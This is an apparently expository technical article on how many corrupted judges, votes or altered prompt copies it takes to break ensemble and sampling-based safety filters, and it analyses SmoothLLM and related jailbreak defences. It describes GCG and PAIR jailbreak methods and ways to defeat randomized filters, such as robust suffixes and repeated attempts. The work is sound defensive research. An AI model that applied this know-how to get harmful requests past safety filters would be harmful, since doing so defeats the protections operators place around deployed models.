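# Breakdown points of AI safety filters that combine many judges or samples

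## What a breakdown point is and how it applies to a yes-or-no safety decision

A safety filter for a language model decides whether a prompt may reach the model, or whether a response may reach the user. Many filters make that decision by combining several scores or votes. An *ensemble filter* gets them from several judges, which are models that score or label the same prompt or response. A *sampling-based filter* gets them by running one model many times, on randomly altered copies of the prompt or on fresh draws of the response. The formula that combines the scores or votes into one result is the *aggregation rule*. Common rules are the mean, the median and the vote.

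OutGuard, the filter in *Safe responses matter* (2026), is an ensemble of small classifiers, each trained on the internal activations of one layer of a single model. Its designers keep the classifiers that score above 0.9 on a validation measure, and the filter releases a generated text if more than half of them vote that it is safe. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) takes a majority vote of seven separate judges, including open-weight classifiers and proprietary models with a safety prompt. That panel labels evaluation data rather than guarding a live system, but the arithmetic of the vote is the same.

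Designers combine opinions partly so that one bad opinion cannot decide the result. The *breakdown point* of an aggregation rule is the smallest fraction of its inputs that an adversary must corrupt to drive the combined result wherever they want. This measure is standard in robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with gross errors in data. A *corrupted input* is a score, vote or sample whose value the adversary chooses, or which has failed in some arbitrary way. Every other input is an *honest input*, though it may still be wrong.

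Statisticians developed the breakdown point for averages of numbers that can be arbitrarily large. A safety filter turns scores that usually lie between 0 and 1 into a yes or a no. Most of the theory still applies, but some of its best-known figures do not, and the mean is rather more robust than its reputation suggests.

### The definition and its history

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley and published it in 1971. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Hampel recalled that he had been working out linear approximations for how a statistic responds to a tiny amount of contamination, and needed some indication of how far he could trust them. The simplest one he could think of was the distance to the nearest point at which the statistic becomes infinite. He credited J. L. Hodges, who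 wrote about the "tolerance of extreme values" in 1967, with a similar intuition. Hampel's later rule of thumb was that the approximations are very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

Hampel's definition concerned samples of unlimited size. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for a finite sample in 1983, and a panel of nine judges needs that one. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, state it as follows. Take a sample x of n values and a rule T. Let y be any sample that differs from x in at most m places. The finite-sample breakdown point of T at x is

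(1/n) × the smallest m for which the distance between T(y) and T(x) has no upper limit.

Hampel never saw the need for one general finite-sample definition of the breakdown point. In his words, "different needs require different definitions", and he wanted people to adapt the concept to their own problems. The definition used for a safety filter is one such adaptation.

### Replacing inputs, adding them, and random contamination

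The definition above counts *replacements*, where the adversary overwrites m of the n values and the sample keeps its size. Donoho and Huber also defined a version that counts *additions*. As *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes it, this version starts with only good observations and adds arbitrary ones. With n good values and m added ones, the corrupted fraction is m/(n + m). The two versions give slightly different breakdown points for the same rule. One added value can ruin a mean, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives the mean's breakdown point as 1/(n + 1), while the replacement version gives 1/n. Statisticians used to argue over which version should have priority. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) credits Yijun Zuo with showing in 2001 how the two relate, which made much of that argument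 moot.

The distinction between replacing and adding inputs still matters in practice for filters. An adversary who fools one judge on a panel replaces an input, while one who writes extra messages into a conversation adds inputs, because each message gets its own score. Suppose nine uncorrupted inputs are all flagged. A rule that blocks when at least five inputs are flagged still blocks however many unflagged inputs are added. A rule that blocks when more than half are flagged lets the item through after nine such additions, because nine out of eighteen is not more than half. But the share rule is harder to trigger falsely. Starting from nine unflagged inputs, an adversary needs ten flagged additions to make it block, compared with five for the count rule.

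Inputs can also go missing. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, a judge that returns no valid label, for instance because its server failed, is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the vote. If five of the seven judges call a response harmful, an attacker can make it count as safe by overwriting two of those five labels, which leaves three harmful votes out of seven. An attacker who can only knock judges offline has to remove three of the five, which leaves two harmful votes out of four, and an even split counts as safe. Removal is a weaker attack than replacement here, though it may well be easier to carry out.

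Huber's 1964 contamination model treats corruption as random. Each value comes from the proper distribution F with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution G with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)F + εG. The number of corrupted values is random, and whether a value is corrupted doesn't depend on what it would otherwise have been. Hampel considered the model too narrow in theory but thought it captured the most important departures from the ideal. In a filter, it suits judges that crash or return garbage at a steady rate. It understates the damage an adversary can do by seeing the scores before choosing which ones to overwrite, so the replacement count is the right measure for that case.

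### Classical values, and the limit at one half

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n. Adding an amount c to one of nine values moves their mean by c/9, and c can be as large as the adversary likes. The median of n values has a breakdown point of ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, as *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it. That is 5/9 for nine values and 5/10 for ten. The trimmed mean sits between them. If it discards the g lowest and the g highest values before averaging, then g wild values always end up in the discarded part and the next one may not, so its breakdown point is (g + 1)/n, roughly the share cut at each end. (The geometric median, which extends the median to judges that return several scores at once, also reaches 1/2, according to *RoPoLL* (2026).)

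No sensible average has a breakdown point above about one half. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives a simple argument for this limit. It applies to any *equivariant* rule, meaning one where adding c to every input adds c to the result. All the rules above have this property. The argument starts with an even number of values and alters them in two ways. Sample A adds c to the first half of the values and keeps the second half unchanged. Sample B keeps the first half unchanged and subtracts c from the second half. Adding c to every value in B gives A, so an equivariant rule's result for A is exactly c above its result for B. As c grows, the two results move apart without limit, so at least one of them must move arbitrarily far from the original result. Each sample changes only half of the original values, so changing half is always enough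 to break the rule.

Davies and Gather illustrate the same point with the six numbers 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ. When λ is huge, three of these numbers are corrupted, but it is impossible to tell which three from the sample. Their general theorem shows that no equivariant average can have a breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, which the median attains.

The ceiling on the breakdown point doesn't apply to rules that lack equivariance. A rule that returns the same number whatever the data has a breakdown point of 1, because bad data can't change its output. Davies and Gather note that prior knowledge of the range in which the answer lies is also enough to produce a breakdown point of 1. That range is known for every filter with scores between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the definition implies that the mean of nine such scores never breaks down, because it always stays between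 0 and 1.

In *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Xuming He (2005) wrote that a claimed breakdown point of 1 tends to make him suspect a misuse of the notion. He preferred to keep to its spirit, the smallest fraction of contamination that could make a statistic "totally uninformative or unusable". For a classification tree, he suggested, breakdown might mean doing no better than a random guess. Oja listed another option, under which a rule breaks down once the set of results the adversary can reach no longer depends on the honest data. Under this definition, a mean of unrestricted numbers breaks down at one outlier, while a mean of non-negative numbers breaks down only when every value is corrupt. The second figure is correct but nearly useless to an operator who wants to know when the decision changes, because the adversary may control almost the whole range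 of results long before every value is corrupt.

### How many corrupted scores flip a decision

Let the filter block an item when the combined score reaches a threshold t. Suppose the item is harmful and every honest judge gives it the score h, with h above t. The distance h − t is the *decision margin*. The adversary wants a *forced pass*, an outcome in which a harmful item gets through, and the most they can do with a corrupted score is set it to 0. If they corrupt a fraction f of the judges, the mean falls to (1 − f)h. The item passes when (1 − f)h is less than t, which rearranges to

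f > (h − t)/h.

The adversary may instead want a *forced block*, in which the filter stops a harmless item. Honest judges give the item a score h′ below t, and the adversary sets the corrupted scores to 1, which raises the mean to (1 − f)h′ + f. The filter blocks the item once f reaches (t − h′)/(1 − h′).

*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) gives a general theory of this kind of count. It defines the threshold breakdown point as the smallest fraction of the data that someone must change to move a statistic by a given amount η. Letting η grow without limit recovers the classical breakdown point of Donoho and Huber. Setting η to the decision margin gives the count for a filter, apart from how the filter treats a score exactly on the threshold. The paper derives formulas for a broad family of estimators. The resulting count depends on the data, whereas the classical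 breakdown point of the same estimators is fixed by the rule. In simulations with 1,000 observations, samples with heavier tails tended to need less contamination for the same shift.

In the following example, each of nine judges returns a score of 0.6 if honest and 0 if corrupted. The filter blocks at 0.5 or above. The trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest scores.

| Corrupted judges | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
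|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 (passes) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 (passes) | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.00 (passes) |

The formula for the mean gives (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6, or one sixth. One sixth of nine is 1.5, so two corrupted judges are enough to pull the mean below 0.5. Two zeros don't change the trimmed mean. With three, one zero remains after trimming, alongside four honest scores, and the average drops to 2.4/5 = 0.48. The median stays at 0.6 until the zeros outnumber the honest scores.

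The rules rank in the same order when judges fail at random. If each judge independently has a 0.2 probability of failing and giving a score of 0, the harmful item gets through about 56% of the time under the mean, 26% under the trimmed mean and 2% under the median. This setup is Huber's model with ε = 0.2 and the worst choice of G.

This ranking depends largely on the thin margin of 0.1. If the honest judges score the item 0.95 instead, all three rules fail at five corrupted judges. With four zeros, the mean is still 0.53, which is above the threshold. On a bounded scale, the gap between the rules is large for borderline items but disappears for blatant ones, even though the classical figures of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 would suggest a large gap at any score.

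With a low enough threshold, the mean can be harder to defeat than the median. If honest judges score a harmful item 0.6 and the threshold is 0.2, an adversary must corrupt seven of nine judges to get the item past the mean, but only five to get it past the median. The low threshold also makes it easier to block harmless items. If honest judges score a harmless prompt 0.15, a single corrupted judge who returns 1 raises the mean to 0.24 and blocks the prompt.

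The table also makes the median look more robust than it is, because its honest scores are all equal. Suppose the nine honest scores are instead 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.55, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The median is 0.55 and the filter blocks. If one corrupted judge changes the 0.95 to 0, the median drops to 0.45 and the decision flips, even though the median's breakdown point is 5/9. By Oja's formula, s corrupted values out of an odd number can move the median up to s places in either direction along the sorted list of honest values. This limit protects the decision much less when the honest scores straddle the threshold than when they cluster on one side of it.

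The choice between the median and the mean matters even when nobody is attacking. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation, scores each item with the median of three judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot decide the score. *DLawBench* compared the median with the mean on 168,383 observations. On the two parts of the rubric that demand the most professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half of the observations by over 0.05. When the benchmark excludes a same-vendor judge and only two remain, it uses the mean, which leaves the panel with no resistance to arbitrary values from a single judge.

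### Votes and the n + 1 trade-off

*DLawBench* describes the median of three scores as the continuous counterpart of a majority vote. For a filter, the two give the same decision, because the median of an odd number of scores reaches t exactly when more than half of the scores do. More generally, a *k-of-n vote* blocks an item when at least k of n voters flag it. If the honest voters are all correct, it is easy to count how many corrupted voters an attack in either direction needs.

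Take a harmful item first. All the honest voters flag it, and the adversary makes m corrupted voters stay silent, which leaves n − m flags. The item passes when n − m is at most k − 1, so a forced pass needs

n − k + 1 corrupted voters.

On a harmless item, honest voters raise no flags, so forcing a block takes k corrupted voters. This number and the number needed to force a pass add up to n + 1 for any k. The options for nine voters are shown below.

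| Rule | Corrupted voters for a forced pass | Corrupted voters for a forced block |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks (k = 1) | 9 | 1 |
| 3 of 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Majority, 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Unanimity (k = 9) | 1 | 9 |

An any-flag rule makes it as hard as possible for an adversary to get a harmful text released, but as easy as possible to get a harmless one blocked. A rule that blocks only when every classifier flags the text does the reverse. OutGuard releases a text only if more than half of its classifiers vote safe, so a tie blocks it. With ten classifiers, an adversary would need to control six to force a harmful text through and five to suppress a harmless one, and the sum is again eleven.

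No rule that must always either block or pass can escape the trade-off. Suppose a rule blocks when all n inputs look the way honest inputs look on a harmful item, and passes when they all look the way honest inputs look on a harmless one. Let b be the smallest number of corrupted inputs that can force a block, and consider a mixture of b − 1 harmful-looking inputs and n − b + 1 harmless-looking ones. An adversary can reach this mixture from the harmless item by changing b − 1 inputs, which is too few to force a block, so the rule must pass it. An adversary who starts from the harmful item can reach the same mixture by changing n − b + 1 inputs. Forcing a pass therefore takes at most n − b + 1 corrupted inputs, and the two counts sum to at most n + 1. This is Oja's argument in a different setting, where one ambiguous sample could have come from either of two honest samples. The smaller count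 is at most ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋, the same ceiling that Davies and Gather found for equivariant averages. Requiring the filter to resist attack in both directions plays the role of equivariance here, and it rules out the constant filter that blocks everything.

For votes, the numbers of corrupted judges needed to flip the decision in each direction add up to the limit of n + 1, but for the other rules the sum can fall well short. Suppose honest judges score harmful items 0.6 and harmless ones 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. With nine judges, it takes five corrupted judges to flip the median's decision in either direction, so the sum reaches the limit of ten. It takes three in either direction for the trimmed mean and two for the mean.

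One way around the limit is to let the filter return no decision. *Do Encoders Suffice?* does a version of this with its labels. It labels a response safe only if no judge votes harmful, labels it harmful only if at least five of the seven judges do, and discards the rest. When all seven judges respond, it takes five corrupted judges to turn a unanimous "safe" into a "harmful" label, and all seven to turn a unanimous "harmful" into a "safe" label. These add up to twelve, where a plain vote of seven allows eight. The drawback is that one corrupted judge can get a safe response discarded. A research team building a data set can tolerate losing rows, but a live filter has to do something with an undecided item, and if it withholds the item, one judge's vote can block the user.

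### Honest mistakes use up the tolerance

The counts above are for the case where every honest voter is right. If e voters would miss a given harmful item, an adversary who corrupts only voters that would have flagged it needs just n − k + 1 − e of them to force a pass. Similarly, if d honest voters raise false alarms, forcing a block takes k − d corrupted voters instead of k. In a majority vote of nine, two honest misses reduce the number of corrupted voters needed to force a pass from five to three, and five misses reduce it to zero. The median of the scattered scores above is an example of this effect. Four of the nine honest scores were already below the threshold, so one corrupted score was enough to change the decision.

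Suppose nine judges decide by majority vote, which in theory tolerates four corrupted judges. Each judge misses a harmful item with probability 0.2, independently of the others. With no adversary, about 2% of harmful items get through. If an adversary controls two particular judges from the start, about 15% do. If the adversary can instead see all nine votes before choosing which two to overwrite, about 26% do.

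Real judges often disagree. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, the seven judges had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So on many items, at least one honest judge is already wrong before any attack begins. The independence assumed in the previous paragraph is also optimistic, because judges that make the same mistakes can use up the whole tolerance at once.

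### The same question in the statistics of tests

Statisticians have long studied yes-or-no decisions as hypothesis tests, which either reject or accept a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is "this item is harmless", then rejecting it means blocking the item, so a forced block is a forced rejection and a forced pass is a forced acceptance. A k-of-n vote on judge scores is close to the sign test, one of the oldest hypothesis tests, which counts how many observations lie above a given value and rejects the null hypothesis when there are too many.

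In "Test Resistance" (1977), Ylvisaker defined a one-sample test's resistance to acceptance and its resistance to rejection. He calculated both for several standard tests and proposed reporting them next to the significance level, especially for large samples. These two resistances correspond to the two columns of the voting table. In "Breakdown Robustness of Tests" (1990), Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy introduced power and level breakdown functions. The power function concerns how much contamination can hide a real effect, which corresponds to the forced pass, and the level function concerns how much can create a false one, which corresponds to the forced block.

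Both functions describe a test in the abstract. Zhang's *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996) instead defines the breakdown point for a sample already collected, as the smallest proportion of observations whose corruption flips the decision. Ke and Avella Medina build on this definition and split it by direction. Their rejection breakdown point applies when the test currently rejects and measures how much of the sample must change to make it accept, while their acceptance breakdown point measures the reverse. In simulations with normal data and samples of 500 to 2,000, they found that the rejection breakdown point was lowest when the true effect was near zero and rose steadily as the effect grew. The breakdown point of the nine judges likewise rose when their honest score went from 0.6 to 0.95. A filter's tolerance for corruption on a particular item therefore depends mostly on how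 clear-cut that item is.

Research on statistical tests also shows that the effect of corrupted inputs can depend on where they fall as well as how many there are. El-Kotory and Ebrahim (2026), in *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression*, study a test of whether the size of the errors in a regression changes across the data. Their robust version sorts the observations, splits them into three equal parts, estimates the spread of each part with a trimmed method, and compares the largest spread with the smallest. With 20 observations in each part and the default trimming, six gross errors in one part (a tenth of the data) are enough to force a false alarm, but fifteen spread evenly across the parts (a quarter of the data) cannot force one. When El-Kotory and Ebrahim contaminated 10% of the observations at random positions, the rate of false alarms rose only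 from the intended 5% to between 7% and 11%. Outliers concentrated in one place, however, distorted the test well before their number reached the breakdown bound.

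## SmoothLLM: a majority vote over altered copies of one prompt

SmoothLLM is a filter that gets all its votes from a single model by giving it randomly altered copies of one prompt. The adversary writes that prompt, so every vote depends on what they write. The counts so far don't describe this case, because they assume the adversary can pick some of the votes and overwrite them.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed SmoothLLM to defend against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Their main target was an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The default version uses about 256,000 queries per suffix. Robey and colleagues noticed that these suffixes are brittle. Randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters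 could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

### The algorithm

SmoothLLM works in five steps.

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes q percent of the characters in each copy at random. It can *swap* characters for random ones, *insert* extra ones, or overwrite one continuous *patch*.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. A judge labels each response 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
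4. The filter averages the N labels. If the average is above a margin γ, normally 1/2, the verdict is "jailbreak", and otherwise it is "harmless".
5. The filter picks at random one of the responses whose label agrees with the verdict, and returns it.

The filter can change any part of the prompt because it doesn't try to locate a suffix. When most copies of an attack fail, the user receives one of the harmless responses, typically a refusal.

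In the GCG experiments, the judge was a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and any response without one of them counted as a jailbreak and was labelled 1. Normal answers to harmless questions therefore also get a 1. Harmless users get these answers because the filter returns a response labelled 1 when the verdict is "jailbreak".

With ten copies, a "jailbreak" verdict needs at least six labels of 1, because an even split counts as harmless. Forcing a pass takes six corrupted votes out of ten, counted as in the previous section.

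### The original results and their cost

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open-weight chat models from 2023. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. Swapping characters and using more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, the rates were 13.9% for Vicuna and 3.1% for Llama 2. The tie rule helps with two copies, since an attack succeeds only if it works on both.

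SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, which a few typos usually don't change. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

When SmoothLLM used four or fewer copies, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing fewer. The models often replied that the garbled prompt was a series of unrelated words, and the phrase-list judge counted that reply as a jailbreak.

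SmoothLLM normally answers a garbled copy of the prompt, so it gives worse answers to harmless prompts. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering patches covering 5% of the prompt with 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, swapping 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%.

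Three later papers compared their own defences with SmoothLLM: *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026). On Vicuna, all three found SmoothLLM strong against GCG, with 0% to 14% of attacks succeeding, but weak against PAIR, with 46% to 66% succeeding. They also found that it greatly reduced Vicuna's accuracy on tests of following precise instructions. Accuracy fell from 47% to 24% in Hase and colleagues' test, from 38.1% to 19.8% in Lin and colleagues' test, and from 46.8% to between 18.7% and 29.2% in Ji and colleagues' test, depending on which of the three kinds of change was used. Robey and colleagues had found that attacks aimed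 at SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones, but later adaptive tests by Lin and colleagues raised the attack success rate on all four models they tried.

### One prompt sets the odds of every vote

Let α be the probability that one altered copy of a given prompt gets a harmless response. α depends on the adversary's choice of prompt and the designer's choice of q and the kind of change. Each vote is then an independent random draw. This resembles Huber's contamination model with ε = 1 − α, except that the adversary influences ε.

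Once α is fixed, the votes are independent, and the number of harmless responses among N copies follows a binomial distribution. The defence succeeds when at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula gives these chances of stopping an attack:

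| α | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The figures for two copies look good in every row because a tie counts as harmless, but that advantage fades as N grows. With more copies, the chance of stopping the attack approaches 1 if α is above 1/2 and 0 if α is below it. A filter with a hundred copies therefore stops the α = 0.4 attack far less often than a filter with one.

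The breakdown point of the vote is therefore a poor measure of how hard SmoothLLM is to beat. On a panel of separate judges, corrupting six votes out of ten might take six times the work of corrupting one. In SmoothLLM, a single prompt with α well below 1/2 will usually corrupt six votes at once. The same prompt will usually corrupt sixty votes out of a hundred too, so adding copies doesn't make it harder to write.

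Changing the margin γ changes the critical value of α. Robey and colleagues tried a tilted vote with γ = (N − 1)/N, which returns "jailbreak" only if every copy is jailbroken. An attack then gets through with probability (1 − α)^N. For α = 0.4 and ten copies, that is 0.6%, compared with 63% under the majority vote. But the tilted vote also refuses more harmless prompts. If 5% of a harmless prompt's altered copies are refused, the tilted vote refuses the prompt 40% of the time, while the majority vote refuses it less than once in 10,000 attempts. This is the same trade-off between forced passes and forced blocks as in a k-of-n vote, expressed in probabilities.

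Robey and colleagues combined the tilted vote with a second change, meant to restore the quality of ordinary answers, which lets the filter answer the original prompt after the vote. They say it does this when the verdict is "harmless". That would undo the defence, because a GCG suffix works on the unaltered prompt. But they measured about the same robustness as with the ordinary vote, and no loss on instruction following, so the paper probably states the condition backwards. Lin and colleagues' filter answers the original prompt only when most of the altered copies get an answer rather than a refusal.

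### Paraphrased copies and votes on single tokens

Random typos leave α low for attacks that work through meaning. *Semantic smoothing*, proposed by Ji and colleagues, keeps the vote but has the model itself rewrite each copy in one of seven ways, including correcting the spelling, summarizing, paraphrasing and translating into French. A small network chooses the kind of rewriting for each prompt. With Vicuna, this cut PAIR's success rate from 100% to 20%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 46% at best. It also reduced the quality of Vicuna's answers much less. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate was 86.9% with no defence, 84.4% with semantic smoothing and 58.7% to 73.1% with SmoothLLM. The comparison somewhat favours semantic smoothing, because Ji and colleagues had trained the network on other prompts from GCG and PAIR.

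A rewriting can also preserve the attack. In one of the paper's examples, a PAIR prompt asks for the steps of mail fraud as part of a story and tells the model to begin with "Sure, here is an explanation". The summarized copy drops some of the fictional setting but keeps the request and the required opening. If most rewritings keep the part that makes the attack work, α stays below 1/2 and the vote fails however many copies the filter makes.

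Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches by scrambling each copy and then rewriting it into normal text. When a trained network chose the rewriting, PAIR succeeded on Vicuna 20% of the time, compared with 22% against semantic smoothing in the same test.

RESTA, the defence by Hase and colleagues, votes on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. It makes ten copies of the prompt and adds random noise to each copy's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to all ten before the next vote. RESTA votes on only the first 20 tokens, because a response that begins as a refusal usually stays one. The model then generates the rest of the response from the clean prompt and those 20 tokens.

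On Vicuna, RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 9%, while the AlpacaEval score fell only from 61.5% to 57.7%. With SmoothLLM, GCG's success rate was 27.8% in the same test. PAIR succeeded 84.1% of the time with no defence, 50% with light noise and 30.4% with heavier noise, which reduced quality more. When Hase and colleagues kept the token vote but went back to changing characters, GCG succeeded 44% of the time, so the vote alone doesn't explain the result.

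The binomial formula doesn't apply to RESTA. Four of ten copies can win a token vote if the other six disagree with each other, and each winning token influences all later votes.

### The certificate and its k-unstable assumption

The binomial formula requires a value for α. To turn the formula into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues had to assume that the attack's suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works if fewer do. Under that assumption, α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

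For swaps, the calculation goes as follows. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the filter picks M of the m positions at random. The number X of picked positions that fall in the suffix has a hypergeometric distribution, the standard one for sampling without replacement:

P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The filter draws each new character from an alphabet of 100, so one replacement in a hundred happens to match the old character and changes nothing. Allowing for that gives α, and the binomial formula then gives the defence's chance of success. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) should stand, which would put α close to zero at ordinary settings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, have the correct term.)

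The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which about 96 belonged to the suffix. If the filter swaps 5% of the characters, it picks eight positions, and between four and five of them fall in the suffix on average. With ten copies, the results depend almost entirely on k:

| k | α | Chance of stopping the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.01 | close to 0 |

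In the last case, swapping 10% of the characters raises α to about 0.8 and the defense's chance of success to about 0.99, but it degrades ordinary answers more. The designer has to choose q without knowing k, and an adversary who knows about the filter has an incentive to look for suffixes with a large k. The certificate is correct for attacks of a given fragility, but it doesn't limit how robust an attack can be.

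### Attack success decays instead of dropping to zero

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real attacks are k-unstable. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks from 500 malicious requests, changed increasing numbers of characters, and measured how often the attacks still worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate didn't fall to zero at any particular k. It decayed roughly exponentially and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted curve was

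success rate after k changes = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

We would expect exponential decay if an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change has probability p of hitting one of them, all k changes miss with probability (1 − p)^k. Patches worked less well than swaps, with a slower decay and a floor of about 4%. PAIR generally decayed more slowly than GCG and levelled off higher.

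The k-unstable assumption understates the defence by assuming that fewer than k changes never stop an attack, but it also overstates the defence by assuming that k or more changes always do. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the assumption overly conservative, even though some attacks in their own measurements succeeded after k or more changes.

Their replacement is a *(k, ε)-unstable* suffix. When at least k of its characters change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. This gives the lower bound

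α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k),

which goes into the same binomial formula. They illustrate it with an organization that runs Llama 2 and wants to stop GCG attacks at least 95% of the time. It sets ε at 0.05, and the fitted curve falls below 0.05 from k = 6 onwards. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, swapping 10% of the characters means 24 changes, about ten of them in the suffix. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough. That is more than the target requires. The bound puts α at about 0.93, so two copies already stop the attack more than 99% of the time, and ten stop it more than 99.99% of the time.

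Those last figures are probably too optimistic. The binomial formula uses α for a single prompt, but the fitted curve is an average over hundreds of prompts. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any alteration and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is still 5%, which fits ε = 0.05, but 5% of attacks get through however many copies are used. Real attacks presumably lie somewhere between this case and the formula's assumption that every suffix has the same α. Running many altered copies of each suffix would give its own α and show where real attacks fall in that range.

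Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge other limits. They tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and the fitted numbers hold for only one pairing of model and attack, so an operator would have to remeasure them for each new pairing. They also assume the attacker can't see the random changes or adjust the suffix in response.

### Certificates from 2026

The guarantee that Lin and colleagues published in May 2026 applies to any majority vote over independently altered copies. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it is enough that

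α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

With ten copies and δ = 0.05, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues describe this bound as tight, but the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough. The gap narrows with more copies, and at N = 100 the bound requires 0.62 while the formula requires 0.58. Showing that α is large enough is again the harder part. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to q, with slope L, and derive how much noise the filter needs. But L, like k, depends on the attack, so an adversary who finds a prompt with a small L escapes the guarantee.

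Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, make no assumption about how fragile an attack is. Their filter hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens from the model in each copy, takes a vote, and abstains if the winning side's lead could be due to chance. They fine-tuned the model to cope with the missing tokens. The certificate treats every copy that shows the model even one changed token as corrupted. If the adversary changes r of n tokens and each copy keeps k of them, the share of copies that show no changed token is

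ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

The breakdown point applies here again in its original sense. A majority vote is safe against arbitrary changes only if more than half of the copies are clean, so ρ has to be above 1/2. But Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy, so a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is more than a majority vote can tolerate.

They nevertheless report that this setting certifies prompts against an average of about 14 changed tokens. The error is in the theorem, which requires the winning side's lead, as a share of all votes, to exceed 1 − 2ρ, while the proof arrives at 2 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the required lead is 0.4 under the theorem but 1.4 under the proof, and no lead can exceed 1. Keeping only 10% of the tokens would allow a valid certificate for up to six changed tokens, but at that setting the model scored 34.2% on MMLU,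 a broad test of knowledge, about half of the 67.9% it scored with 70% kept. The measured results don't depend on the theorem. On Llama 3, the defence reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### What repeated attempts do to a random filter

All these figures are for a single attempt. SmoothLLM draws new random changes every time, so an adversary whose prompt fails can submit it again and hope for a luckier draw. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of T attempts succeeds with probability

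1 − (1 − p)^T.

A defense that fails on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. At the 95% target in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the adversary has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 99.4% chance in 100.

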